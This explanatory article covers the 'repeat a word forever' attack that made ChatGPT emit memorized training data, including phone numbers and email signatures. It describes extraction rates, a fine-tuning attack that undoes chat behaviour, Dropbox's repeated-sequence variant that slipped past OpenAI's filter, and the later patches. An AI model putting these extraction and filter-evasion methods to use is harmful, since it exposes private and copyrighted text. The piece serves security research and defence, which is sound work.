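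An ordinary search through nine terabytes for every output would take far too long, so the team used a suffix array, which lists all positions in a text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts at each position. For "banana", with the letters numbered from 0 to 5, the sorted endings are "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na" and "nana", so the list is 5, 3, 1, 0, 4, 2. Any string that occurs in the text is the beginning of one of these endings. To find "nan", a program checks whether it comes before or after the middle entry, discards the half of the list that can't contain it, and repeats. Doubling the text adds one step, and a single list for nine trillion characters would need about 43 steps.

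The full suffix array took up 45 terabytes, so the team split it into 32 parts that each fit into one machine's memory. Building the array and running all the paper's searches took three weeks on that machine.

### Why ChatGPT seemed to have memorized almost nothing

The random snippets that extracted training data from open models didn't work on ChatGPT, because a chat model answers a snippet instead of continuing it. So the researchers asked gpt-3.5-turbo, the model behind ChatGPT's programming interface, to write out five random tokens and continue. In one example, the model copied the tokens correctly, then asked how it could help.

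Only 0.02% of the 50 million tokens ChatGPT produced belonged to copied passages. This was a smaller share than for OPT 1.3B, a small and comparatively weak open model. By this measure, ChatGPT seemed to have memorized less than any other model in the study.

The researchers suspected that alignment was hiding text gpt-3.5-turbo had memorized, rather than that the model had memorized very little. Larger models tend to memorize more, and gpt-3.5-turbo performed too well to be smaller than the open models. Results from gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a closely related model that follows instructions but isn't built for conversation, supported this. Given the same kind of snippets, it copied at about 40 times the rate of gpt-3.5-turbo.

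### What changed when the model had to repeat a word

Nasr and colleagues then told gpt-3.5-turbo to repeat one word forever and searched their dataset for the text that followed the run. The word "forever" wasn't essential, since the model often diverged after fewer than 200 copies. According to *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024), a thesis by a team member, the model diverged almost every time, but only a fraction of those replies contained training data.

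| Model | Prompt | Share of output tokens in copied passages |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-3.5-turbo | random snippets | 0.02% |
| OPT 1.3B | random snippets | 0.03% |
| LLaMA 65B | random snippets | 0.79% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | random snippets | 0.85% |
| RedPajama 7B | random snippets | 1.44% |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | one word repeated | about 3% |

The last row follows from the team's best-known result, that repeated words made ChatGPT emit training data 150 times more often. According to the team's blog post, over 5% of ChatGPT's output in the most effective setup was training data.

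The factor of 150 is less certain than the 3%, because it comes from dividing by a very small number. In a later test with 1,000 snippet prompts, Nasr and colleagues measured 0.08% rather than 0.02% for gpt-3.5-turbo, which would reduce the factor to less than 40. The factor also compares the repeated-word attack with an earlier attack rather than with everyday conversation, for which the team gives no rate.

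To test whether alignment had hidden the memorized text, the researchers took the 1,000 longest extracted passages, gave gpt-3.5-turbo all but the last 50 tokens of each, and asked for the rest. It produced the exact ending in 3.5% of cases, although it had already written all of these passages. In another 4%, it was off by no more than five tokens. Given the same beginnings, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct produced the exact ending in 75% of cases.

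This is strong evidence that the chat model still held text that ordinary prompts didn't bring out. It also suggests that the text came from the pre-training both models shared, since OpenAI probably trained them further on different data. The 75% doesn't measure how much of the training data either model had memorized, because the test used only passages that had already been extracted once.

### What came out

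The 2023 paper reports extracting more than 10,000 unique memorized examples for $200. The 2025 revision gives the exact number as 27,171, or less than a cent per example, though its introduction still has the earlier figure. Examples counted as unique can still overlap, since the 100 longest include four copies of the same text about the silent-film actor Harry Carey.

Most of the examples were short, but several hundred were longer than 1,000 characters. The longest, a website's terms of service, had more than 4,000. ChatGPT wrote 93% of the memorized strings only once, so the total doesn't come from a few repeated passages.

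Besides the novels and poems, the researchers found the full abstract of a *Nature* article, bibliographic data from hundreds of research papers, fragments of JavaScript and copyright notices. Some replies mixed two sources, such as two widely used software licenses. Others contained a bitcoin address and web addresses with long random strings, which a model is very unlikely to produce by chance. 404 Media searched the web for the published outputs and traced passages to CNN, Goodreads, Wikipedia and a casino wholesaler.

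Some of the text concerned private individuals. One reply to the "poem" prompt contained the email signature of a company founder, with a cell phone number. To see how common this was, the researchers searched 15,000 replies for names, birthdays, phone numbers, addresses, social media accounts and similar details. They found these details using fixed search patterns and a language model, then looked up each one in the nine-terabyte dataset. Memorized personal information appeared in 16.9% of the replies. Of the replies that seemed to contain personal information, 85.8% contained details that were in the dataset.

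This check was weaker than the 50-token rule. A phone number found in both places is very unlikely to be a coincidence, but a common name or birthday easily could be. The 2025 version reports a narrower count, which used automatic patterns that aren't fully reliable and found phone numbers or email addresses in 1,455 of 15,309 replies (9.5%). Neither percentage measures harm, since many businesses put their contact details on the web so that people can find them.

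### Which words worked

The amount of training data extracted depended heavily on the repeated word. Nasr and colleagues tried around a hundred single-token words, letters and symbols, and "company" produced 164 times as much training data as "know". Some words made the model diverge less often, and some led to less copied text even when it did diverge. No simple property of the words seems to explain the ranking. For example, the letters "b" and "j" were among the most effective, while "u" and "h" were among the least.

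Words of two or more tokens never produced training data because the model never diverged on them. This is consistent with the run lengths measured on gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct.

The repeated word also influenced the output. The novels and poems came from prompts with "book" or "poem", and obscene words produced more explicit content. Any explanation of why training text appears therefore has to account for the prompt still influencing the output after the run.

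### Estimating the total

The team also wanted to know how much ChatGPT would reveal to someone with a larger budget. Ecologists face a similar problem when they count fish in a lake. They mark $N$ fish, return them, later catch $K$ fish and count the number $L$ that are marked. If all fish are equally easy to catch, the lake holds about $NK/L$ fish. But some memorized passages are easier to extract than others, and these turn up in both samples, which makes $L$ too large and the estimate too small.

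Nasr and colleagues used the Good-Turing method to estimate how many memorized strings ChatGPT could produce in total. Under this method, the probability that the next memorized string is new is about the number of strings seen exactly once divided by the total number seen, counting repeats. ChatGPT produced 93% of its memorized strings once, 4% twice and the rest a handful of times. When the team's budget ran out, about four in five further memorized strings would therefore have been new. The team simulated further draws one at a time, updating the counts after each, and estimated a total of at least 1.5 million unique 50-token sequences.

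The researchers don't trust this estimate. When they applied the same method to the first billion tokens of GPT-Neo 6B's output, it predicted about 3.6 million memorized sequences, but they extracted more than 30 million from 500 times as much output. The estimate became accurate only after they had extracted about 500 million examples, and the ChatGPT experiment had collected less than a thousandth as many.

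The researchers compared the rate at which new sequences appeared in ChatGPT's output with the rate for GPT-Neo 6B. If ChatGPT's curve continued like GPT-Neo's, ChatGPT would have memorized hundreds of millions of 50-token sequences, or about a gigabyte of text. The total is only a gigabyte because the sequences overlap. A passage of 1,000 tokens contains 951 of them, so each one adds little more than a token.

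The gigabyte estimate is much less certain than the count of extracted examples. It assumes that two models that reveal new text at similar rates early on will continue to do so. But in the team's own data, Pythia 1.4B at first revealed more unique text than GPT-Neo 6B, then slowed down and fell behind. ChatGPT was still revealing new text at close to its initial rate, so it could probably have revealed far more than the team extracted, but $200 of queries isn't enough to tell where the total would level off.

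### Why the count is a lower bound

The count leaves out any training text that isn't in the nine-terabyte dataset. To test how much the dataset's size mattered, the team searched only parts of it. A random 200-gigabyte sample contained a little under 20% of the matches, and the trend across sample sizes suggested that doubling the full dataset would add about 20% more. The dataset therefore seemed nearly large enough.

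The researchers manually checked 494 outputs by splitting them into 50-token pieces and searching for the pieces with Google. They found 150 of the outputs on the web, while the automatic method had identified only 70. Part of the difference is because the manual check accepted nearly identical text, while the automatic method required at least 80% of an output to match. But the web also contains kinds of text that the four datasets lack, and adding more text from the same sources wouldn't supply them. RefinedWeb produced fewer matches than The Pile, though it is more than twice as large.

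The count could also be slightly too high, because the matches include alphabetical lists of countries and sequences of dates, which a model could write correctly without having memorized a particular page. But a model couldn't reproduce a bitcoin address or a whole poem without memorizing it.

An attacker without the dataset would also need a way to tell copied text from invented text. The researchers proposed a score that compares how predictable a passage is to the model with how well an ordinary compression program shrinks it, on the theory that memorized text is unusually predictable only to the model. Their figures don't support their description of the results as highly accurate. At the lowest threshold, slightly more than 30% of the selected outputs were on the web, the same share as in the whole sample (150 of 494). Raising the threshold left that share about the same at first and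 eventually lowered it. Searching the web for each output, as 404 Media did, would be slower but more reliable.

### Other models

In 2023, Nasr and colleagues wrote that the attack worked on gpt-3.5-turbo but on no other commercial model they had tested. The 2025 version confirms that it failed on GPT-4, but adds Gemini 1.5 Pro as a partial exception. That model, which Google released after the first paper, diverged in 44% of 3,750 replies. Copied passages made up 0.35% of the tokens in those replies and came from 23 documents. The experiment cost $113, or about $5 per document.

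Divergence was common in the twelve open models, but copying training data was rare. Pythia's two versions switched to training data in fewer than 0.05% of cases, and LLaMA 65B in fewer than 0.14%. Repeating a word is of little use against such models, because they have no chat training to escape and prompting them with random snippets already extracts plenty of text. The 2025 version also describes a second attack, which uses OpenAI's fine-tuning service to teach a chat model to continue text again. This attack extracted training data from gpt-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 at higher rates than repeated words had.

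## Why does memorized training text sometimes come out?

No one has shown why a run sometimes leads a model to copy training text exactly. Researchers have suggested three explanations. The run may break the assistant behavior that a chat model learned during alignment, so that the model continues text as a base model does. The run may resemble the start of a new document, so that the model writes a likely opening. Or the run may leave the model very uncertain about the next token, and memorized text may tend to follow such uncertainty. All three could be true, but the evidence for them differs a lot in quality.

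### What the model has memorized

A long run of a repeated token can bring out only text that the model memorized in training. Nasr and colleagues suspect that ChatGPT memorized an unusual amount because OpenAI trained it for many epochs, or passes over the same data. Small models are cheaper to run, so developers often train them on far more text than would produce the best model for the same training budget. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, which Meta trained on 2 trillion tokens, outperforms a 13-billion-parameter model trained on only 1 trillion. Good web text is limited, so a developer who wants that many tokens has to reuse text.

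The researchers tested part of this idea on models trained for between 1 and 44 epochs, or passes through their data. They extracted a larger share of the data from the models trained for more epochs. But those models also had smaller datasets, so the larger share wasn't necessarily more text. The claim that ChatGPT was trained for many epochs is also a guess, since OpenAI has not described its training.

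Passages that occurred many times in the training data were also easier to extract from GPT-Neo 6B. This fits what came out of ChatGPT, which included software licenses, terms of service and "The Raven", all of which appear on many web pages. But removing duplicates doesn't solve the problem. Copied passages made up 0.58% of the output of a Pythia 1.4B model trained on deduplicated data, compared with 0.45% for the standard version.

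Once a model has begun a passage it has memorized well, it is likely to keep reproducing it. If each correct next token has a probability of 0.99, the model writes 50 of them in a row in about 60% of attempts, compared with only 0.5% at a probability of 0.9. The main thing left to explain is how a run of "poem" leads a model into a memorized passage.

### Breaking the assistant behavior

Alignment hides memorized text but doesn't erase it. Nasr and colleagues point out that a model takes several epochs of other training to forget a memorized passage, and that pre-training often lasts orders of magnitude longer than fine-tuning.

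Alignment can hide much of what a model has memorized. When Nasr and colleagues prompted the base and chat versions of LLaMA-2 70B with 1,000 five-token snippets from Wikipedia, copied passages made up 4.1% of the base model's tokens and none of the chat model's. Fine-tuning a chat model to continue documents again partly reverses this. Fine-tuning on 1,000 ordinary documents raised the share of copied tokens from 0.08% to 4.3% in gpt-3.5-turbo and from 0.6% to 4.8% in GPT-4, not counting text from those documents.

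A run might have a similar effect without changing the model's weights. The markers that show whose turn it is come before the run, so they lose attention along with the instructions as the run grows. The model is then left with text that hardly looks like a conversation, and most of its training text was not conversation either. This is only an inference from the results on dilution.

If the loss of assistant behavior were the whole explanation, ChatGPT should copy training text about as often after a run as a similar model without chat training. About 3% of ChatGPT's tokens belonged to copied passages. For the comparison model, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, the share was 0.85% in the first test with snippets and 2.5% in the later test with 1,000 snippets. ChatGPT's rate is close to the later figure but more than three times the earlier one, so the comparison is weak evidence either way.

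The explanation also implies that runs should release training text from other chat models, but this prediction did badly in one test. In *Retracing the Past*, Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025) sent each of six open models 500 prompts asking for repetition. None of the 1,500 responses from the three aligned LLaMA-family models contained a copied passage. The table shows results for four of the six models with several kinds of prompt. Each figure is the share of 500 responses that contained at least 50 consecutive tokens from public training datasets.

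| Prompt | LLaMA-1 65B | LLaMA-2 70B | OLMo 7B | LLaMA-2-Chat 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token, repeated | 0% | 0.2% | 0% | 0% |
| End-of-text token, repeated | 1.0% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Five tokens from Wikipedia | 7.0% | 8.6% | 1.4% | 0% |
| 20 random tokens | 7.4% | 10.8% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Input optimized to raise uncertainty | 16.0% | 22.2% | 6.0% | 1.2% |

Zero in 500 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate was roughly the same, with passages from 23 documents in 3,750 responses, so the open chat models may be no more resistant than Gemini. Ko and colleagues don't report how often the aligned models diverged, and a model that refused the task or repeated the token until the end had no opportunity to copy anything.

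### Starting a new document

In 2023, Nasr and colleagues proposed that a long run of one token has an effect similar to that of the token that separates documents in training. Developers join many documents into one training sequence and put a special token at each boundary. One document usually doesn't help predict the next, so the model learns to ignore whatever comes before the boundary token. Inserting this token after a prompt might make the model ignore the prompt and begin a new document, but OpenAI's interface doesn't let users insert it.

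To see whether a run could have the same effect, the researchers gave LLaMA 7B a long run and compared the copies with the BoS token, LLaMA's counterpart to the boundary token. In the last layer, the copies' attention queries quickly shifted to point in nearly the same direction as the BoS token's. Queries from ordinary text generated by the model did not shift this way. The researchers conclude that the model predicts similar next tokens after a run and after the BoS token, which would amount to starting over.

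Similar queries make similar predictions likely but don't guarantee them, because the last layer still adds to the hidden state after it computes the queries. A more serious problem is that LLaMA 7B diverged after long runs but didn't emit training data, so resembling the BoS token is not enough to bring memorized text out.

Theorem 4.1 leads to the slightly different prediction that, after a long run of "poem", the model should choose its next token as if the whole text so far were that single word, without a BoS token. This would explain why ChatGPT wrote poems after "poem" and passages from novels after "book", since a document that opens with "poem" is more likely than most to contain a poem. If the run had looked exactly like a BoS token, the choice of word should have made no difference.

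However, a model that had not fully converged could show the same pattern, because it would still have some information about the request. The theorem also covers only the first new token. For later tokens, Xiang's result implies that the text before the run has little effect if the run is long enough.

Anyone with an open model could test the prediction by collecting thousands of continuations of a single token and comparing them with the text that follows a run of the same token. If the prediction is right, the two sets should cover similar subjects and contain copied passages at similar rates. Neither Nasr and colleagues nor Yona and colleagues ran this test.

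In the closest published experiment, shown in the second row of the table, the prompt repeated the end-of-text token, which signals a new document much more directly than a run of "poem" does. LLaMA-2 70B produced copied text in 4 of 500 responses to these prompts, compared with 1 after runs of ordinary tokens and 43 after Wikipedia snippets. The difference between 4 and 1 could easily be chance. The model seems to rarely begin a new document with memorized text, whereas even five tokens from a real article can lead it to text it has memorized. The test may understate the effect, because prompts that repeat a single token differ in little but length, so the responses may not vary much.

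Copied passages also don't have to start where a document starts. Nasr and colleagues report that in the fine-tuned models, the first copied token came after text with no match in the datasets, on average 71 tokens into the output of gpt-3.5-turbo and 104 tokens into that of GPT-4. A model that has stopped repeating a token may likewise write its own opening and then start copying a memorized passage. If so, the new-document explanation accounts for the change of subject, and whether a copy follows depends on chance and the amount of memorized text.

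### High uncertainty before the copy

Ko and colleagues looked for a measurable sign that separates copying from other kinds of divergence. Of their 500 repetition prompts to LLaMA-2 70B, 78% made the model diverge, while in the other 22% it kept repeating the token. They then followed the entropy of the model's predictions token by token. If the model gives token $u$ the probability $p_u$, the entropy in bits is

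$$H = -\sum_u p_u \log_2 p_u$$

A prediction that is certain has an entropy of 0 bits, and a choice among 8 equally likely tokens has 3 bits. Each additional bit doubles the number of equally likely choices.

Ko and colleagues conclude that a sustained spike in entropy precedes memorized text, and that such text doesn't seem to appear without a spike. They don't claim that a spike is enough to produce it. They illustrate their finding with three responses. Given "dictionary" 50 times, the model went on repeating it. Given "Debug" 50 times, it diverged into meaningless text. Given the euro sign 50 times, it wrote the psalm that begins "The Lord is my shepherd", and its entropy stayed high over several tokens just before the psalm.

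For runs, this conclusion rests on very little data. Only one of the 500 responses to repetition prompts (0.2%) contained copied text, and it is probably the psalm. One success in 500 is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 0.005% and 1.1%, and a single case can't show that copying never happens without a spike. Entropy is also likely to rise whenever a model leaves a run and changes the subject, because many subjects are possible. Ko and colleagues say that the spikes before meaningless text are usually lower and shorter, but their only figures come from other kinds of prompt.

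Those figures are in their appendix. For responses with a copied passage, they averaged the entropy over the five tokens before it, and for responses without one, over the first five generated tokens. With prompts of 20 random tokens, the averages were 6.64 bits with a copied passage and 6.10 bits without, equivalent to choosing among about 100 and 69 equally likely tokens. With Wikipedia snippets given to fine-tuned chat models, the averages were 7.21 and 3.81 bits, equivalent to about 148 and 14 tokens.

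The second gap is large, but it is based on at most 13 cases, even if the average pools all three fine-tuned models, because they copied passages word for word in only 7, 5 and 1 of their 500 responses. The two averages also come from different places in the text. If a copied passage starts with the first generated token, the five tokens before it are the Wikipedia snippet, and any model is uncertain about the first few tokens of a text. The appendix doesn't describe how the calculation treats such cases.

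Ko and colleagues provide better evidence because they raised the uncertainty on purpose. Inputs optimized to raise it produced copied text in 22.2% of LLaMA-2 70B's responses, twice the rate for random tokens, and in 6.0% of OLMo 7B's, five times the rate for random tokens. Uncertainty therefore seems to promote copying in base models. But raising it did not increase exact copying in LLaMA-2-Chat while the chat training was intact. The rate was 1.2% for both optimized inputs and random tokens.

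It is less clear why uncertainty has this effect. Ko and colleagues suggest that confusion destabilizes the way a model generates text, but this describes the finding more than it explains it. A model with little guidance from its context may produce whatever was most common in training, and text with many duplicates is both common and well memorized. This would also connect the uncertainty to the idea of a new document, since a model has the least guidance at the start of a text.

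### The Pythia example

Yona and colleagues' circuit explains why a run can look like the start of a text, but not why memorized text would follow. They list this among the limitations of their work, writing that it remains unclear how attention sinks lead to the leakage of training data. But they also write that models other than ChatGPT diverge on repeated tokens and output their training data.

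The evidence for that claim is one response from Pythia 12B, whose training data are public. After 50 copies of "as", the model wrote that 3D printing begins with a 3D model, which software then slices into thin layers. Yona and colleagues found a similar explanation on a web page in the training data and call the output a rephrasing of it. The longest sequence the two passages share is five words, "model is then sliced into", ignoring the quotation marks around "sliced" on the web page. Nasr and colleagues require a match of about 38 words to count output as memorized.

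Any two short introductions to 3D printing would probably be this similar, because almost all of them describe the same steps, including the digital model and the slicing. The example shows that Pythia changed the subject after the run and had learned something about 3D printing, but not that it had memorized this page. The very low copying rate in two smaller Pythia models is another reason to doubt that it had.

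Yona and colleagues also list LLaMA-1's passage on 19th-century America as a potential leak, but they don't report a match for it.

### Why repetition mattered for ChatGPT

Long runs of a repeated token are not inherently better than other prompts at bringing out memorized text. In LLaMA-2 70B, snippets from Wikipedia worked far better. In ChatGPT, runs worked better because they got past the chat behavior that had kept snippets from working.

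This still doesn't explain why gpt-3.5-turbo was so much more vulnerable than GPT-4 and the aligned LLaMA models. It may have memorized more than the LLaMA models, and its training may have made it less stable on long runs than GPT-4. Only OpenAI could check these guesses.

### Memorization in production models since 2023

Studies from 2025 and 2026 find that production models still contain memorized text. The usual test for discoverable memorization largely fails to detect it, because chatbots don't usually complete a sentence that a user begins. According to *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), the test also works best for short passages. Even at a probability of 0.99 per token, a model would reproduce a 1,000-token passage exactly in only about 0.004% of attempts. A low score therefore doesn't show that a production model has memorized little.

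Fine-tuning brings out more memorized text. Nasr and colleagues gave fine-tuned versions of gpt-3.5-turbo the beginnings of excerpts from published books. At best, the models continued about 4% of the excerpts exactly for at least 50 tokens, and GPT-4 reached about 6%. The rates for text the models had seen could be higher, because nobody outside OpenAI knows which of the books were in the training data.

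*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports a larger effect for whole books. Without fine-tuning, GPT-4o (2024) copied no more than 26 words in a row from any of 81 books. After fine-tuning, all three models in the study often wrote long verbatim passages. Several books then scored above 40 on the study's measure of how much of a book a model reproduces, compared with an average of 7.4 for the original GPT-4o. Because of cost, the study tested only GPT-4o on the books without fine-tuning.

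Fine-tuning on Virginia Woolf's works made models reproduce passages from books by unrelated authors, about as well as fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's works did. Fine-tuning on machine-generated text had almost no effect. The study attributes the difference to pre-training, since Woolf's works were almost certainly in the training data and the machine-generated text was not. Undoing the assistant behavior is therefore probably not enough to make a model reproduce books. Familiar text seems to reactivate what the model learned in pre-training, and a run of one word contains hardly any familiar text. If that is right, the run must have made ChatGPT output memorized text in some other way.

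## How do the patches on deployed services work, and what do they miss?

In a service such as ChatGPT, other software receives the user's message, passes it to the model and returns the reply. The operator can add a check at any of these points without retraining the model. Between November 2023 and January 2024, OpenAI began to refuse prompts that contained runs of a repeated token, interrupt replies that repeated a word, cut off requests that took too long and warn users that they might be breaking its rules. These patches blocked the published attack, but none is known to have removed memorized text from the model.

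### Exploits and vulnerabilities

*Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* anticipated this outcome. It distinguishes a vulnerability, which is a flaw that someone could attack, from an exploit, which is an attack that uses the flaw to do harm. Its example is a program that builds database commands by pasting in whatever the user types. Someone who enters a username containing "drop table users" could delete the list of users. A firewall that rejects every request containing "drop table" would stop that attack, but the program would still paste user text into its commands, and there are other ways to achieve the same result.

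The exploit against ChatGPT was a request to repeat a word. The team names two vulnerabilities behind it: language models can diverge, and they memorize training data. OpenAI could block the exploit fairly easily by training the model to refuse such requests or by filtering out prompts and replies with many repeats. The vulnerabilities are much harder to understand and fix, and the team warned that other exploits for them might look nothing like this one.

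Nasr and colleagues' second attack used OpenAI's fine-tuning service and cost $3 for gpt-3.5-turbo. After they fine-tuned the model on strings they had extracted earlier, 16.9% of the tokens it wrote belonged to passages copied from training data, almost six times the share they got with repeated words. A filter for repetition can't detect this attack, because neither the prompt nor the reply needs to contain a run of repeated tokens. Nasr and colleagues also expect it to be harder to patch, since OpenAI would have to change the fine-tuning service significantly.

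### Refusing prompts that contain a run

A prompt filter checks the user's text before the model processes it. OpenAI hasn't published how its filter works, but the simplest design would count consecutive repeats of a token and reject any request that exceeds some limit. This takes very little computation, and a blocked run can't weaken the model's instructions.

The first defense against repeated tokens that Dropbox observed was a filter that covered only repeated single tokens. Breitenbach and Wood write in one passage that it was in place by the time the extraction paper came out in November 2023, and in another that OpenAI added it afterward. It was still working on January 4, 2024, when OpenAI's API refused a long run of a one-token word.

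The filter's scope matched what researchers knew at the time. Nasr and colleagues had found that ChatGPT diverged only on single-token words, but they had asked the model to write most of the run itself. In January 2024, Dropbox engineers found that prompts repeating longer sequences passed the filter and could make GPT-3.5 diverge.

One GPT-3.5 reply contained text from the documentation of an open-source command-line program. Breitenbach and Wood marked 112 matching tokens in four sentences and concluded that the model had memorized the text, because it was extremely unlikely to produce more than 100 matching tokens in sequence by chance. But the sentences differ from the web page in several places and none has more than 43 matching tokens, so the match might fail the test that Nasr and colleagues used, which requires 50 in a row. The model still almost certainly copied the text, because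 such similar wording would not arise by accident.

GPT-4 also produced training text in these tests. One reply contained a passage from the Book of Genesis that was nearly identical to the 2016 edition of the English Standard Version. The passage didn't appear every time Dropbox sent the prompt. The repetition brought out wording that GPT-4 didn't give when asked to quote the known versions of one of the verses.

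This result shows that GPT-4 could diverge into memorized text. It is weak evidence of how much rare or private text the model would have revealed, because the Bible is one of the most widely copied texts on the web. Nasr and colleagues' repeated-word attack had failed on GPT-4, but it used different prompts, so the two findings are compatible.

Dropbox reported its findings to OpenAI on January 24. OpenAI asked for 90 days to confirm and fix the problem, and soon confirmed that both models were vulnerable to training-data extraction. By January 29, its filter also blocked the longer repeated sequences. OpenAI could probably act this quickly because a filter can be changed without retraining the model. It let Dropbox publish before the 90 days were over, and the article appeared on March 19.

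Even the wider filter misses short prompts that ask the model to write the run itself, because those prompts contain no run. On January 29, the API still accepted a request for GPT-4 to repeat a phrase forever, and processed the request until it timed out. The filter also doesn't block long prompts without repetition, which can weaken instructions too, though less than a run does.

The filter may also refuse legitimate prompts that contain runs of a repeated token, such as source code, even when the model could have answered well. OpenAI hasn't published the filter's limit or said how many ordinary requests the filter affects.

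A prompt filter also protects only the service that runs it, so anyone who downloads an open model gets the weights without the filter. Breitenbach and Wood wrote that the attack also worked on many popular open models, and that organizations hosting such models would have to build their own defenses. They left the evidence for this to a later post.

### Refusing the request or interrupting the reply

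Short requests to repeat a word forever need a different defense, and reports from December 2023 suggest that ChatGPT had two.

The first patch was a refusal. When Business Insider asked ChatGPT to repeat "computer" forever, it apologized, said it couldn't fulfill the request, and invited other questions, according to IBTimes UK's *ChatGPT Now Refuses To Repeat A Word Forever, Here's Why*. This sounds like a reply the model wrote itself, which would mean OpenAI had trained or instructed it to refuse, but outsiders can't be sure.

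A long run weakens the model's assistant behavior, including refusals of this kind. A refusal should therefore work well against a short request, which leaves the model's instructions intact, and less well against a prompt with thousands of copies. A prompt filter works better against the long prompt than the short request, so the two defenses complement each other.

The second defense acted on the reply. Mezha.Media, citing 404 Media, reports that ChatGPT repeated "computer" several dozen times before an error message appeared. The message interrupted the repetition, so the service was probably checking the text as the model wrote it. If the check always acted that early, it would usually have prevented divergence, which often began within 200 copies but seldom within a few dozen.

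This defense also made ordinary users' requests fail. Chakravarti (2023), in *ChatGPT will take serious offense if you ask it to repeat*, reports that a request to repeat "dog" 505 times also ended in an error message. Someone might want 505 copies of a word to test a program or fill a page. Blocking only the word "forever" would have caused these users less trouble, but the attack would still have been possible, since the model could diverge well before 505 copies.

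A check for repetition misses copied text, because once a model has left the run and begun to reproduce a news article, its output is no longer repetitive. Promptfoo's *Divergent Repetition Plugin*, the documentation of a public testing tool, recommends filters for personal information as well as for repetitive patterns. A filter for personal information would have removed some of the most harmful output of the 2023 extraction, such as phone numbers, but not the poems, novels and software licenses. It would also remove contact details that a user has good reason to ask for, such as the phone number of a business.

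A more direct check would compare each reply with the training data and stop it when it contains a long copied passage. Only the developer could do this fully, because only the developer has the data. The check would work against any exploit that makes the model copy text word for word, including the fine-tuning attack. It would also block legitimate quotations unless the developer exempted common texts, and a version that required exact matches would miss near-copies. The public accounts of OpenAI's patches describe no such check. Even with this check, the memorized text would remain in the model, and a different system built on the same weights could still release it.

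### Terms of use

The error message led to reports that OpenAI had banned the request. In December 2023, 404 Media's *Asking ChatGPT to Repeat Words ‘Forever’ Is Now a Terms of Service* reported that ChatGPT flagged such requests as a violation of its terms of service and content policy. But the message warned only that the content "may" be a violation. Chakravarti notes that OpenAI's rules, last updated in March 2023, didn't specifically forbid asking ChatGPT to repeat words forever.

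The warning therefore probably came from an automatic check that used OpenAI's standard message, not from a new written rule. Terms of use can give a company grounds to close an account and may discourage people who are only curious, but they don't change what the model writes for someone who ignores them.

The patches can also discourage people who look for flaws in order to report them. Nasr and colleagues and the Dropbox engineers both found problems by sending ChatGPT unusual prompts, and OpenAI used their reports to improve its defenses. A rule that treats every such prompt as abuse, with no exception for security research, would make these reports less likely.

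### Long replies and their cost

Repetition can cause a problem even when the model never diverges. Most short questions get fairly short answers because the model stops once it has answered. A request to repeat something forever has no natural end, so a model that obeys it may keep writing until it fills its context window, the maximum amount of text it can handle.

Breitenbach and Wood's test with GPT-4 shows how much output a short prompt can trigger. Their prompt was eight tokens long, and their version of GPT-4 had a 32,000-token window, so the model could write about 4,000 tokens for each token of the prompt. It had written more than 10,700 tokens when the connection closed after ten minutes, or about 18 per second. At that speed, filling the window would take about half an hour.

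The ten-minute limit came from a proxy, a server that passes messages between the user and OpenAI's own machines. OpenAI's server allowed more time. After ten minutes, customers who had asked for the complete answer at once received only an error, while those receiving the text piece by piece could keep what had already arrived. Breitenbach and Wood couldn't tell whether the model kept generating text after the proxy closed the connection. If it did, it was using computing time on a reply that nobody could receive.

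An attacker could use such requests to slow a service down or run up the bill for a company whose application depends on it. Breitenbach and Wood point out that it is hard to find short prompts that make a model fill its whole context window, especially one of 32,000 tokens.

By January 29, OpenAI had added a time limit on its own server. Requests that exceeded it ended with a message advising the customer to set a lower maximum number of output tokens. OpenAI did not confirm that the long requests were a bug, and its advice leaves much of the responsibility with the customer.

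An output cap is more precise than a time limit. A cap of 1,000 tokens always stops the reply at the same length, while a time limit allows more text when the service is fast than when it is busy. At the speed Dropbox measured, that cap would have ended the GPT-4 test in less than a minute. Neither limit restricts how many requests one person can send, so a service needs a separate limit for that.

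Both limits also cut off long replies that users want, such as a translated chapter or a large program. The right cap depends on the application. A tool that answers questions about documents rarely needs more than a few hundred tokens, while a writing assistant may need thousands.

Caps on output length do little to protect training data. If a model diverges after repeating a token 200 times, a 1,000-token limit still leaves room for about 800 tokens of other text, and a copied passage of 1,000 characters takes up only about 200 tokens.

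### Do current models still diverge?

Nasr and colleagues wrote in 2025 that OpenAI had patched their attack but that the general problem of divergence remained. Their experiments date from late 2023 and early 2024, and their test of Gemini 1.5 Pro appears to be the most recent published check of whether repeated words make a closed commercial model output training text. No one seems to have published tests from 2025 or 2026 of whether a long run of a repeated token makes the current closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google diverge. The three companies don't seem to have made any public statement on the question either.

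The lack of reports is only weak evidence that the problem is gone, because a service that refuses a prompt keeps outsiders from finding out what its model would have done with it. Chroma's tests with long inputs and Duan and colleagues' work on loops covered closed models, but neither included a search for copied training text.

More is known about open models because public security scanners now include the attack. ZAP's *Fuzz AI Files* provides test prompts for divergence, and garak, which sends known attacks to a model and scores the replies, has two relevant tests. The first reproduces the 2023 attack with four words, and the second is based on Dropbox's work with repeated tokens.

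The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) publishes results from garak. The table shows scores for six open models, all hosted by Together AI. Each model has two records, one for the repeated-word test and one for the repeated-token test. For gpt-oss-20b, the repeated-word record is AVID (2026). The third column counts replies that another detector in the repeated-word test recognized as refusals.

| Model | Repeated-word test, passed (of 36) | Refusals detected (of 36) | Repeated-token test, passed (of 256) |
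|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI) | 36 | 32 | 254 |
| Kimi K2 0905 (Moonshot AI) | 36 | 0 | 54 |
| Gemma 3n E4B (Google) | 35 | 0 | 203 |
| Rnj-1 (Essential AI) | 34 | 29 | 174 |
| LFM2 24B (Liquid AI) | 27 | 1 | 74 |
| Mistral Small 24B (Mistral) | 19 | 0 | 255 |

The models rank very differently on the two tests. Mistral Small has the worst result on the repeated-word test and the best on the repeated-token test, while Kimi K2 has a perfect result on the first and the worst on the second. This is probably because the two tests use almost opposite criteria for a good reply.

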